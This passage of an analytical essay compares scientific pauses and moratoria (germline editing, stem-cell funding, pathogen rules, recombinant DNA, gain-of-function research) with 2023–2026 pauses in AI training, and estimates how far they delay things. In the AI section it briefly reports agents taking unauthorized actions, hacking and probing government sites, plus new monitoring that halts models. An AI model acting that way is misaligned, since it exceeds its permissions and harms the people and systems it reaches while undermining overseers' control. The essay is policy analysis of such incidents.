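It also can't be transferred directly to germline editing, because demand for editing differs from demand for mitochondrial replacement. A woman whose eggs all contain many faulty mitochondria can't solve the problem by choosing among her embryos, whereas most couples at risk of other genetic diseases can. Britain's choice of which technique to allow wasn't random, since a team in Newcastle had spent years developing mitochondrial replacement and affected families had campaigned for it. The same sentence in an American spending bill could therefore prevent dozens of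 births from mitochondrial replacement and almost none from germline editing.

In Britain, mitochondrial replacement led to only eight births in ten years even though it was legal and medically useful, partly because the regulator did not license the Newcastle clinic until 2017 and approves patients one at a time. A few years without births after a ban on germline editing would therefore be unremarkable. The Greek and Ukrainian clinics offered mitochondrial replacement mainly to women with ordinary fertility problems, for whom its benefit is much less certain. A count of women with mitochondrial disease would have missed them. Estimates of a dozen American births a year could understate the demand for editing in the same way.

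### A moratorium call and a group of start-ups

In May 2025 three organisations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). The call, which they repeated that November in response to news about commercial projects, has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*). In August 2026 Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* gave lack of medical need as the first of three reasons for waiting at least ten years. If they are right about medical need, a moratorium would prevent few births of children edited for medical reasons, and most of its effect would have to come from stopping enhancement or careless experiments.

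Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who spent six years in the field, told Undark that he had seen no sign of anyone pushing embryo editing towards clinics until 2025, when several companies started doing so at the same time.

- **Manhattan Genomics**, first called Manhattan Project, was the first company to announce publicly that it wanted to make gene-edited babies, according to NPR (2025). It closed in March 2026. Its co-founder Cathy Tie blamed a conflict between the founders, while the other founder, Eriona Hysolli, told WIRED that they had disagreed over a separate company of the same name in the Cayman Islands (WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* has both accounts).
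- **Origin Genomics** is Tie's next company, which she launched the same month. Origin Genomics said that it would work only in the United States and under independent ethical oversight. In September it was testing its technology on cells in New York, as Stein reported.
- **Preventive**, in San Francisco, has raised $30 million. Its backers include Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Fortune (2025). It reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, but its founder says that it is still doing preclinical research.
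- **Bootstrap Bio** advertises genes for height and intelligence. One of its founders has suggested testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras.

No law became looser in 2025, so legal change can't explain the timing. Better editing tools might, and so might the American government's enthusiasm for deregulation and IVF. If better tools are the reason, technical difficulty was probably holding companies back before 2025, along with fear of He Jiankui's fate. Either way, lack of demand is a less convincing explanation for the quiet years.

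Laboratory work has also become more open. University of Cambridge (2026) announced in June that its scientists had used base editing on human embryos to study a gene needed for early development. The Columbia preprint appeared the same month, and Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* quotes a scientist who thinks the Columbia work may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among American academic laboratories not to edit embryos. Egli disagrees that the work opens the way to enhancement, because it revealed harms that only a medical need could justify. Amato, who advises Preventive, called the method "promising" in Zimmer (2026). Restraint on editing embryos for research thus seems to be weakening, while restraint on using them to start pregnancies holds.

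### Does investment measure demand?

Investors put money into germline editing while it was still forbidden, and the amounts are public. These amounts seem to measure demand directly, and the cloning debate had little evidence of this kind. A bereaved father reportedly spent about $500,000 on Clonaid's laboratory, but the $30 million for germline editing is 60 times as much and comes from people with a record of successful investments.

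The amount is hard to explain by medical demand in the United States alone. If Preventive made a profit of $50,000 on each child, it would need 600 births to recover $30 million. At a dozen births a year, that would take 50 years, even if every eligible couple became a customer. So the investors probably expect much wider use or large foreign markets, or they don't mainly want a profit. Preventive is a public benefit corporation, which pursues a social aim as well as profit, and Armstrong could give money to a cause he likes without expecting it back.

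The bans also affect investment. A company that can't legally sell its product is worth less, so $30 million may understate what investors would pay without the bans, though it may also include a bet that the bans will soon end. The money also reflects what a few rich people believe about future parents, not what parents would buy. Deposits from couples would be better evidence, particularly if a company collected them before any change in the law and told the couples the true failure rates.

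The companies' lobbying is better evidence about the restraint than their funding is. Manhattan Genomics wanted Congress to revise the budget clause, and a company has little reason to lobby against a rule that doesn't constrain it. The Columbia results suggest that a careful company would wait even without the rule, so the rule may not be what is keeping these companies from producing a birth today. For a careless company, it could be the main obstacle. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing, creates another obstacle by forbidding licensees to use its tools for human germline modification.

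Several forecasts could soon help to separate these explanations. Berry said in June 2025 that a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Amato said the same month that the technology was three to five years from being ready for patients. The three organisations behind the moratorium call thought the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade. If Amato is right and the companies still have money in 2030, but no edited child has been born in the United States or anywhere with looser rules, weak demand will look like a more likely explanation. If births begin in the places with looser rules but not in the United States, that will be the best evidence so far that the American clause makes a difference.

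## Delay, displacement and measured research output

Three gene-edited children and no cloned ones are too few cases for much statistical analysis. But scientists write thousands of papers a year, so a restraint that slows a whole field should noticeably reduce that number. Measuring the reduction requires an estimate of how many papers they would have written without the restraint.

### Difference-in-differences

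A common way to get that estimate is to look at a similar group that the restraint did not affect. Suppose a government restricts one field of research and leaves a neighbouring field alone. The invented numbers below are papers per year.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted field | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Unrestricted field | 80 | 120 | +40 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −30 |

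If the restricted field's annual output would otherwise have grown by 40 papers, as its neighbour's did, it would have reached 140 instead of 110. The restriction therefore reduced output by 30 papers a year, or 21% of the expected total. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Someone who looked only at the restricted field might conclude that the restriction was harmless, because output there still rose.

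The estimate assumes that the two fields would have moved in parallel without the restriction. Researchers can check whether they did so before the restriction, but not whether they would have continued to. The estimate also depends on what "parallel" means. If it means equal percentage growth, the restricted field would have grown by 50%, as the unrestricted one did, and reached 150 papers, so the loss is 40 papers.

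The assumption also fails if the restriction changes the comparison field. If scientists write ten papers in the comparison field instead of the restricted one, the restricted field's count falls by ten and the comparison field's count rises by ten. The estimated loss is then 20 papers, although the total number of papers has not changed.

### American limits on stem cell funding

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin was the first to isolate human ones, using a method that destroys embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal agencies to fund research on the human embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but not on new ones. He set no limits on private or state funding.

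*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated how this policy affected American research. It took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted how many papers cited them each year. For comparison, it used 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. That field also began growing rapidly in the United States in 1998, but it needs very different techniques and faced no new policy.

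The study measured the difference between American and foreign output on stem cells, then subtracted the same difference for RNA interference. It did this because science was spreading to other countries anyway, so the American share would probably have fallen in both fields.

| Period | American stem cell output compared with the level expected |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
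| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |

Output was lowest in 2003, at about 40% of the expected level. By 2007 it was statistically indistinguishable from that level.

Researchers at the top 25 American universities had almost recovered after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Rich universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had about $50 million from donors by 2006, and it kept this work physically separate from federally funded projects. State funding came too late to start the recovery, since the first state to pay out research grants, New Jersey, did so in December 2005. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 but showed no effect after that.

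The fall in output in 2001 is hard to explain by the policy alone. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year from start to publication, so a decision in August can't have halved output in the same year. They point to the uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put a hold on grant applications that the previous one had invited. But to explain the whole fall, that uncertainty would have had to stop projects almost immediately, so part of the fall may have another cause.

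It is also debatable whether the policy was a restriction. No federal grants had gone to this research before 2001, so Bush loosened the rules compared with the past and tightened them only compared with what scientists expected from the Clinton administration's guidelines of August 2000. The study's counterfactual is a third baseline, in which the balance between American and foreign stem cell research would have shifted without the policy as it did for RNA interference.

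Displacement probably inflates the estimate. A project that moved from Boston to Singapore would lower the American count and raise the foreign one, and the limits seem to have encouraged independent research in countries without them. The worldwide loss of research output was therefore probably smaller than the American loss.

When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells as the comparison, they found a clear American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. If scientists had just switched to those cells, this comparison should have made the loss look larger. Many laboratories worked with several kinds of stem cell, so the policy may have hurt American work on the permitted kinds too.

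### American rules for dangerous pathogens

Research output can also rise under a restraint. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act, which restricted who could work with certain pathogens and required laboratories to secure them and keep detailed records. The government also greatly increased funding for research on these pathogens.

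In 2010 a team led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University published an analysis of papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws. It used *Klebsiella*, a bacterium the laws did not cover, as a comparison. The number of papers per year and the number of scientists writing them both rose after 2002, but each paper cost far more. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that anthrax researchers published an average of 17 papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and 3 afterwards. For Ebola the figure fell from 14 to 6, according to Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*.

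Some scientists told Casman that paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that research money was being spent on cameras, guards and walls. An army virologist told Grant that she had needed about a month in 1998 to get clearance for a top-security laboratory. By 2010 new staff needed six to nine months before they could enter even a less secure one.

Authors also entered and left anthrax and Ebola research faster than before, but not *Klebsiella* research. Collaboration between American and foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax studies that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, presumably the safer part of the field.

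Papers per dollar is a poor measure of the laws' effect because the new rules and the new money arrived together. If the number of anthrax papers doubled while papers per $1 million fell from 17 to 3, spending must have risen more than elevenfold. Few fields could turn eleven times the money into eleven times the papers, especially if some of it paid for buildings. A comparison with *Klebsiella* can't separate the two causes, since research on it had neither the new rules nor, presumably, the new money. The interviews are good evidence that the rules slowed people down, but the rules probably don't account for the whole fivefold rise in cost per paper.

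### Why fewer papers does not mean less danger

Neither study measured the harm the restrictions were meant to prevent. The stem cell policy aimed to keep federal money from encouraging the destruction of embryos, but the study of it counted papers. Embryos might have been destroyed in other countries instead. The pathogen laws aimed to prevent attacks and thefts, but Casman's team counted papers, authors, collaborations and costs.

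The number of papers can be a poor measure of how much a ban reduced risk, because most of the danger in a field may come from very few experiments. If a field produces 1,000 papers a year and ten of them account for 90% of the risk, a rule that stops 300 of the others lowers the risk by only about 3%. Stopping the ten would lower it by 90%, but hardly anyone would notice the change in the number of papers.

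Less research can increase the danger, because the same field produces vaccines and treatments. *Pathogen Security* cites a warning by Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that the American rules might hinder work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable. More research under tighter rules isn't clearly safer either. After 2002 more scientists wrote papers on anthrax and Ebola, and each additional person with access to a pathogen could make a mistake or steal it.

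It would be better to count the dangerous experiments themselves and record when each one stopped and resumed. This is partly possible for moratoria on a few specific kinds of experiment.

### From the length of a pause to the length of a delay

The nominal length of a pause, which is how long the restraint lasts, can be much longer than the effective delay. In an invented case, a laboratory needs 12 months of restricted experiments followed by 12 months of other work, so it would finish after 24 months. A one-year pause stops the restricted experiments before they start. If the laboratory can do the other work during the pause, it still finishes after 24 months.

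| | Months |
|---|---|
| Nominal length of the pause | 12 |
| Other work that the team does early, during the pause | −7 |
| Time saved afterwards by hiring extra staff | −3 |
| Effective delay | 2 |

If a pause makes a laboratory finish a project after 26 months instead of 24, but a competitor in a country without the pause was going to finish after 25, the world gets the result only one month late. The pause has displaced the result from one laboratory to another, even if nobody moves. Sometimes people do move, as some doctors and patients did for mitochondrial replacement.

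A rebound is a recovery in activity after a restraint ends or people find ways around it. Output may return to the level expected without the restraint, or rise above it for a while and make up the lost output. American stem cell research had returned to its expected level by 2007, but there is no sign that it made up the loss. If the expected output had been the same every year, the shortfalls from 2001 to 2007 would add up to almost three years' worth of American papers. Any particular discovery did not necessarily come three years late, because scientists elsewhere kept working.

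### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, and usually put the result into bacteria, which copy it. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and giving them DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours. They worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people. They asked only for caution with a third kind, putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria.

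The letter had no legal force, but nobody is known to have defied it. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. The most dangerous experiments would stay on hold. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines for the scientists it funded.

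The pause therefore lasted about seven months if it ended at Asilomar, and almost two years if it ended with the guidelines. It lasted longer for some experiments with tumour viruses, which the guidelines prohibited until NIH relaxed its rules in 1979.

The effective delay is much harder to estimate. Scientists could do a lot of other work with recombinant DNA in the meantime, and the technique was so new that many laboratories were still learning it. The 1974 letter probably delayed most of the field by a matter of months.

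The guidelines may have delayed some projects more than the moratorium did. A Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria took its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England in 1978 because the rules for using human DNA were strict. The California company Genentech and its partners built the insulin genes chemically, which avoided the strictest rules, and succeeded first. So the guidelines moved one team abroad and favored a substitute method, but may not have delayed bacterial insulin.

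The pause had a lasting effect on how laboratories manage risk. NIH has kept its guidelines, with many revisions, for half a century. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that would cover all biohazards, remove red tape for low-risk research, and strengthen each institution's biosafety committee.

There is much less evidence that the pause prevented an outbreak. In 1979 American researchers reported that bacteria carrying DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. By then most scientists thought the early fears had been exaggerated. If they were right, an outbreak was unlikely even without the pause. The polyoma experiment had to wait for a maximum-security laboratory, so the precautions delayed some of the evidence that they were stricter than necessary.

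### Gain-of-function research, 2012 to 2017

Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily or infecting new species. The argument over these experiments became public after two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), American government advisers first recommended publishing the papers with some details removed. When that proved unworkable, they had to choose between publishing everything and nothing.

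A voluntary moratorium on the bird flu work began in early 2012, as Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* recounts. The scientists had planned to stop for 60 days, but the halt lasted about a year. It could only delay further experiments, not keep the existing results secret, because both papers were published in full during that year.

On 17 October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the United States stopped funding gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause 38 months later, on 19 December 2017, once the health department had issued a framework for reviewing such projects.

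The pause affected 21 projects, but ten of them later received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. If those ten waited between 2 and 24 months and the other 11 waited the full 38, the average wait was between 21 and 31 months.

The US funding pause delayed some projects longer than others. The virologist Ron Fouchier said in 2017 that he hoped to resubmit bird flu proposals that had been approved before the pause and then put on hold. Those experiments were probably delayed for close to the full length of the pause. If a team gave up on a project, the delay could be permanent unless someone else did the work. The pause affected Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands because he wanted American money, but it did not stop researchers who had another funder. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch wanted to extend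 it to privately funded experiments for that reason.

A difference-in-differences analysis of only 21 projects would reveal little. Officials also chose which projects to exempt, so the 10 that resumed early are not a fair comparison group for the 11 that did not.

### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". New rules on risky pathogen research were due to take effect the next day. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Those rules would otherwise have applied, so the order's effect is the difference between what followed and what the rules would have achieved.

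NIH (2025) announced in June that it would end support for some foreign projects and suspend others. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, puts the number of suspended projects at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. Treatment Action Group, an American health organisation, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis grants and reported that NIH had flagged another 172 awards of all kinds for possible suspension.

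These were probably not the most dangerous projects. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. In a joint letter, the American Society for Microbiology and other organisations complained that the orders had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for over 40 years. According to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff had removed projects they did not consider dangerous from the list, but a senior official told them to submit those too. That September, Reason (2025) found signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. The number of suspended projects is therefore a poor measure of how much the order reduced the danger.

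According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), the replacement policy came out on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months after the deadline. The policy (United States Government, 2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. An independent board must review projects that might fall under the ban.

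The suspensions continue until the board exists and agencies have issued detailed guidance. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the date for implementing the policy, but by early December the agencies had apparently not published the guidance. Projects that stopped in the summer of 2025 have been on hold for well over a year, though the order was supposed to produce new rules in four months.

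Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy's vague wording could make it either too permissive or too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

The policy may make displacement easier to measure. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report each year any work of this kind that they do with other funding. If those reports increase while federal projects disappear, the work has probably moved to private funders. But outsiders may never see the details, because the government will treat them as confidential business information where appropriate. Companies without federal funding don't have to report anything. Purely computational research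 remains legal in most cases, so some scientists may switch to designing pathogens on computers without making them.

### Can a pause that only delays succeed?

A short delay can be enough if the aim is to have safety rules in place before the dangerous work begins. Suppose a technology will arrive in 24 months and the rules for using it safely will be ready in 26. A two-month delay removes the unprotected period. If the rules need 36 months, the same delay only shortens that period from 12 months to 10. If each unprotected month carries a 1% chance of a serious accident, the delay lowers the total risk from about 11% to just under 10%.

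This calculation assumes that the pause doesn't change when the rules arrive. But a pause that ends only when rules exist gives everyone who wants to resume work a reason to help write them. The recombinant DNA pause probably made the rules arrive sooner for this reason. Scientists wanted to get back to work, and NIH issued guidelines 16 months after Asilomar.

The people who want to resume research often don't control the timetable, and a government that is happy to see the research stop has little reason to hurry. The review framework for gain-of-function research took more than three years, and the policy that followed the 2025 order took almost 15 months instead of four.

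Judged by timing alone, the pause succeeded, because the 2017 framework was in place before the projects without exemptions could resume. But the framework also had to make the work safer. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, told reporters that the new policy was not "a particularly significant change". The molecular biologist Richard Ebright, a critic of the research, objected that the framework did not explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks. If they were right, the work was only slightly safer after the 38-month pause than before it.

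A pause can also delay safeguards. If the tuberculosis projects would have led to better drugs or vaccines, suspending the projects makes patients wait longer. In the earlier example, a pause that delays the technology by two months and the safeguards by three makes the unprotected period a month longer.

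## AI pauses so far, and how much they delayed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available, eight days before the letter's date. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory agreed to the pause, yet six months later nobody had released a model clearly better than GPT-4.

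### The six months after the letter

Google released PaLM 2 in May 2023, and in July Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training PaLM 2, the largest of the three, took about a third as much computation as training GPT-4. If the pause was meant to prevent the release of a model more powerful than GPT-4, every lab complied.

But the letter was about training, and Google announced in May that it was training a new model called Gemini. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest version took about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, compared with 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. When Google announced that version in December, it reported better results than GPT-4's on most standard tests. Google didn't publish the training dates, but much of the training very probably took place during the six months. So at least one company seems to have done what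 the letter asked companies not to do, and outsiders could work this out only after the six months had ended.

OpenAI seems to have complied, though probably not because of the letter. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". He also complained that the letter lacked technical nuance and said OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter left out. He gave no indication that OpenAI had changed its plans.

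A six-month lull was also not unusual. OpenAI took about 33 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If clearly better models arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of none in any six months is 83%, and at twice the rate it is 70%. If an effective letter would have raised the chance of a lull to 95%, the likelihood ratio is between 1.1 and 1.4, so the lull is almost no evidence that the letter worked.

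Companies also hold models back for their own reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. Anthropic released that model in March 2023, before the letter came out. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. An outsider who looks only at release dates will therefore often see six months without a release while companies are training, testing or waiting.

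Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, less than four months after the letter, and it released its first model, Grok, that November. Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so building it was compatible with the letter, but it hardly suggests that the signatories expected the field to stop advancing.

### What stopped in 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in a signed statement called "Pacing the Frontier", to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic then each announced two interruptions to their training.

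On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a model called Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company promised to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. Eleven days later it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the evidence about Astra and a security incident as the reasons for the pause.

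Anthropic disclosed its own pause about two weeks later. The company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, also after incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). This was a change of position. Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause as long as it followed its safety guardrails (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

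Anthropic's later delay affects pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the paragraph about the delay from an essay Amodei published on 30 November. Amodei says the main aims are to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it does what its developers intend.

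| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for its newest models, for two weeks. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. | Smaller training runs and evaluations | A security incident, and Astra's possible hacking abilities |
| Anthropic, disclosed around 1 September | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Sales of released models | Incidents |
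| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | Sales of released models | Security incidents |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Other research, and sales of released models | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no incident behind it |

The details of OpenAI's August pause come from Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. None of the four pauses stopped all AI research at a company, and only OpenAI's September pause is known to have covered employees' use of the most advanced models in their own work.

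Even the length of a pause can be hard to see from outside. OpenAI's training pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Counting from one announcement to the other would give 28 days, because AP, in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, dated the decision to pause to 25 September, and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company announced on 23 October that it had resumed.

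News coverage also confused Anthropic's pretraining delay with a separate decision about releases. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. The release pause keeps a model from the public, but Anthropic can still use it to do research and build the next one. The pretraining delay leaves current models on sale and postpones one that doesn't exist yet. As in 2023, whether a company has paused depends on which event one counts.

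If the aim was to put safeguards in place before continuing, OpenAI's short pauses may have achieved something even if they delayed its models very little. After the August pause, it added monitoring that alerts staff to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes and stops the model if they can't resolve the problem in time. In September it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and by the time it resumed, it had cut off internet access for the training of its most advanced models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan in September that both companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls.

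### Delays that nobody called a pause

AI companies often miss their own deadlines. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed its largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In December 2023, *The Information* reported that Google had postponed launch events for Gemini because the model didn't reliably handle some non-English queries. Elon Musk promised Grok 3 by the end of 2024, and xAI released it on 17 February 2025.

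That last slip was about seven weeks, slightly longer than the delay Anthropic announced in November, and nobody described it as a safety measure. A software fault or a shortage of electricity could cause the same delay. Outsiders cannot tell any of these from a pause, because they see only that a model has not appeared.

This makes Anthropic's six weeks hard to interpret. If half of all big training runs start at least six weeks late for ordinary reasons, there was an even chance that this one would have started in January anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be spending the time on the later stages of training "as part of a natural cycle". Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that somebody would blow the whistle. That is some reassurance against an outright lie, since many employees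 must know the training schedule. But if the delay was real and hardly set the company back because it had other work to do, there would be nothing to expose.

### Forty-two days or two

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate the effective delay (how much later the target event arrives because of a restraint) for Anthropic's measures. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

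The project expects more from another of Amodei's measures, a waiting period. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same AI Futures model to estimate how waiting periods would affect the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

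| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
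| 60- to 90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | 3½ to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A delay of 42 days can matter much less than a wait of 14, as a rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Because pretraining starts six weeks late, the new model is ready six weeks late. In the meantime, Anthropic's researchers keep working with the old model's help. They lose about 2.4 days of progress if the new model would have made them 6% faster, and 14 days if it would have made them 50% faster.

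A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Suppose that the speed of AI research is proportional to the capability of the AI that helps with it, and that researchers always have to use AI that is w days old. Then

progress at time t = r × capability at time t − w

and capability grows exponentially at a rate s that satisfies s = r × exp(−sw). If capability would double every 100 days without a wait, a 14-day wait stretches that to about 109 days. A milestone that was 150 days away now arrives about 14 days late, and one that was 300 days away arrives about 28 days late. The close match with Lifland's figures is partly luck, since the 100 days is invented. But it shows why the delay grows with the distance to the milestone and can end up longer than the wait itself.

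As Gould and Bostock point out, research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. This keeps the delay from being longer.

### What the estimates depend on

The two-to-three-day figure assumes that dangerous capabilities depend on general research progress rather than on any single training run. If they require the particular model that Anthropic has postponed, the delay could be close to the full six weeks, minus any time recovered because the extra research improves the model.

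OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common limit on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give reasons to think that pretraining is not the bottleneck. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later stages of training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. Companies would also keep finding better algorithms while the limit held, and could use them all at once when it ended. The group calls this an overhang, and thinks almost every way of slowing AI creates one. The same rebound followed other research pauses. In Anthropic's case, the January run would benefit from two more months of new ideas than a November run would have.

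How much AI speeds up research is another crucial assumption. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) now prefer to estimate when AI will automate coding from how much it speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speedup factor and assume that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady pace. Engineers who work twice as fast with AI today would then work three times as fast after one doubling, five times after two and nine times after three. They previously relied on the length of tasks that AI can complete, but found it unclear what length would amount to full automation. The new method avoids that problem but still extrapolates from a short record.

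Lifland's waiting-period figures also depend on generous assumptions. He assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. He also assumes that the 14-day wait lasts until the milestones, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. He describes all of these figures as medians of wide distributions.

The effect also depends on what competitors do. If a rival would have reached the dangerous capability on the same day as Anthropic, delaying only Anthropic doesn't delay the capability's arrival at all. This helps to explain why Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, while Lifland finds an effect of two or three days. Amodei is measuring how far the delay sets a company back in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months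 apart, and Lifland is measuring how much it postpones the danger.

But Lifland's estimate covers only the late start. Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). That could easily slow the company by more than two or three days, particularly if those employees don't move back.

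The AI Futures Project wants a much longer, international slowdown, so low estimates for Anthropic's measures suit its argument. But it also calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and says its pretraining estimate errs on the low side, which a group trying only to belittle Anthropic would have left out. Gould and Bostock got similar results, but this is weak confirmation because they used the same model. Their numbers are best read as the results of one set of assumptions. The order of magnitude of the estimated pretraining delay seems plausible, but only if AI research doesn't depend on that one run.

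### A simulation with known chemistry

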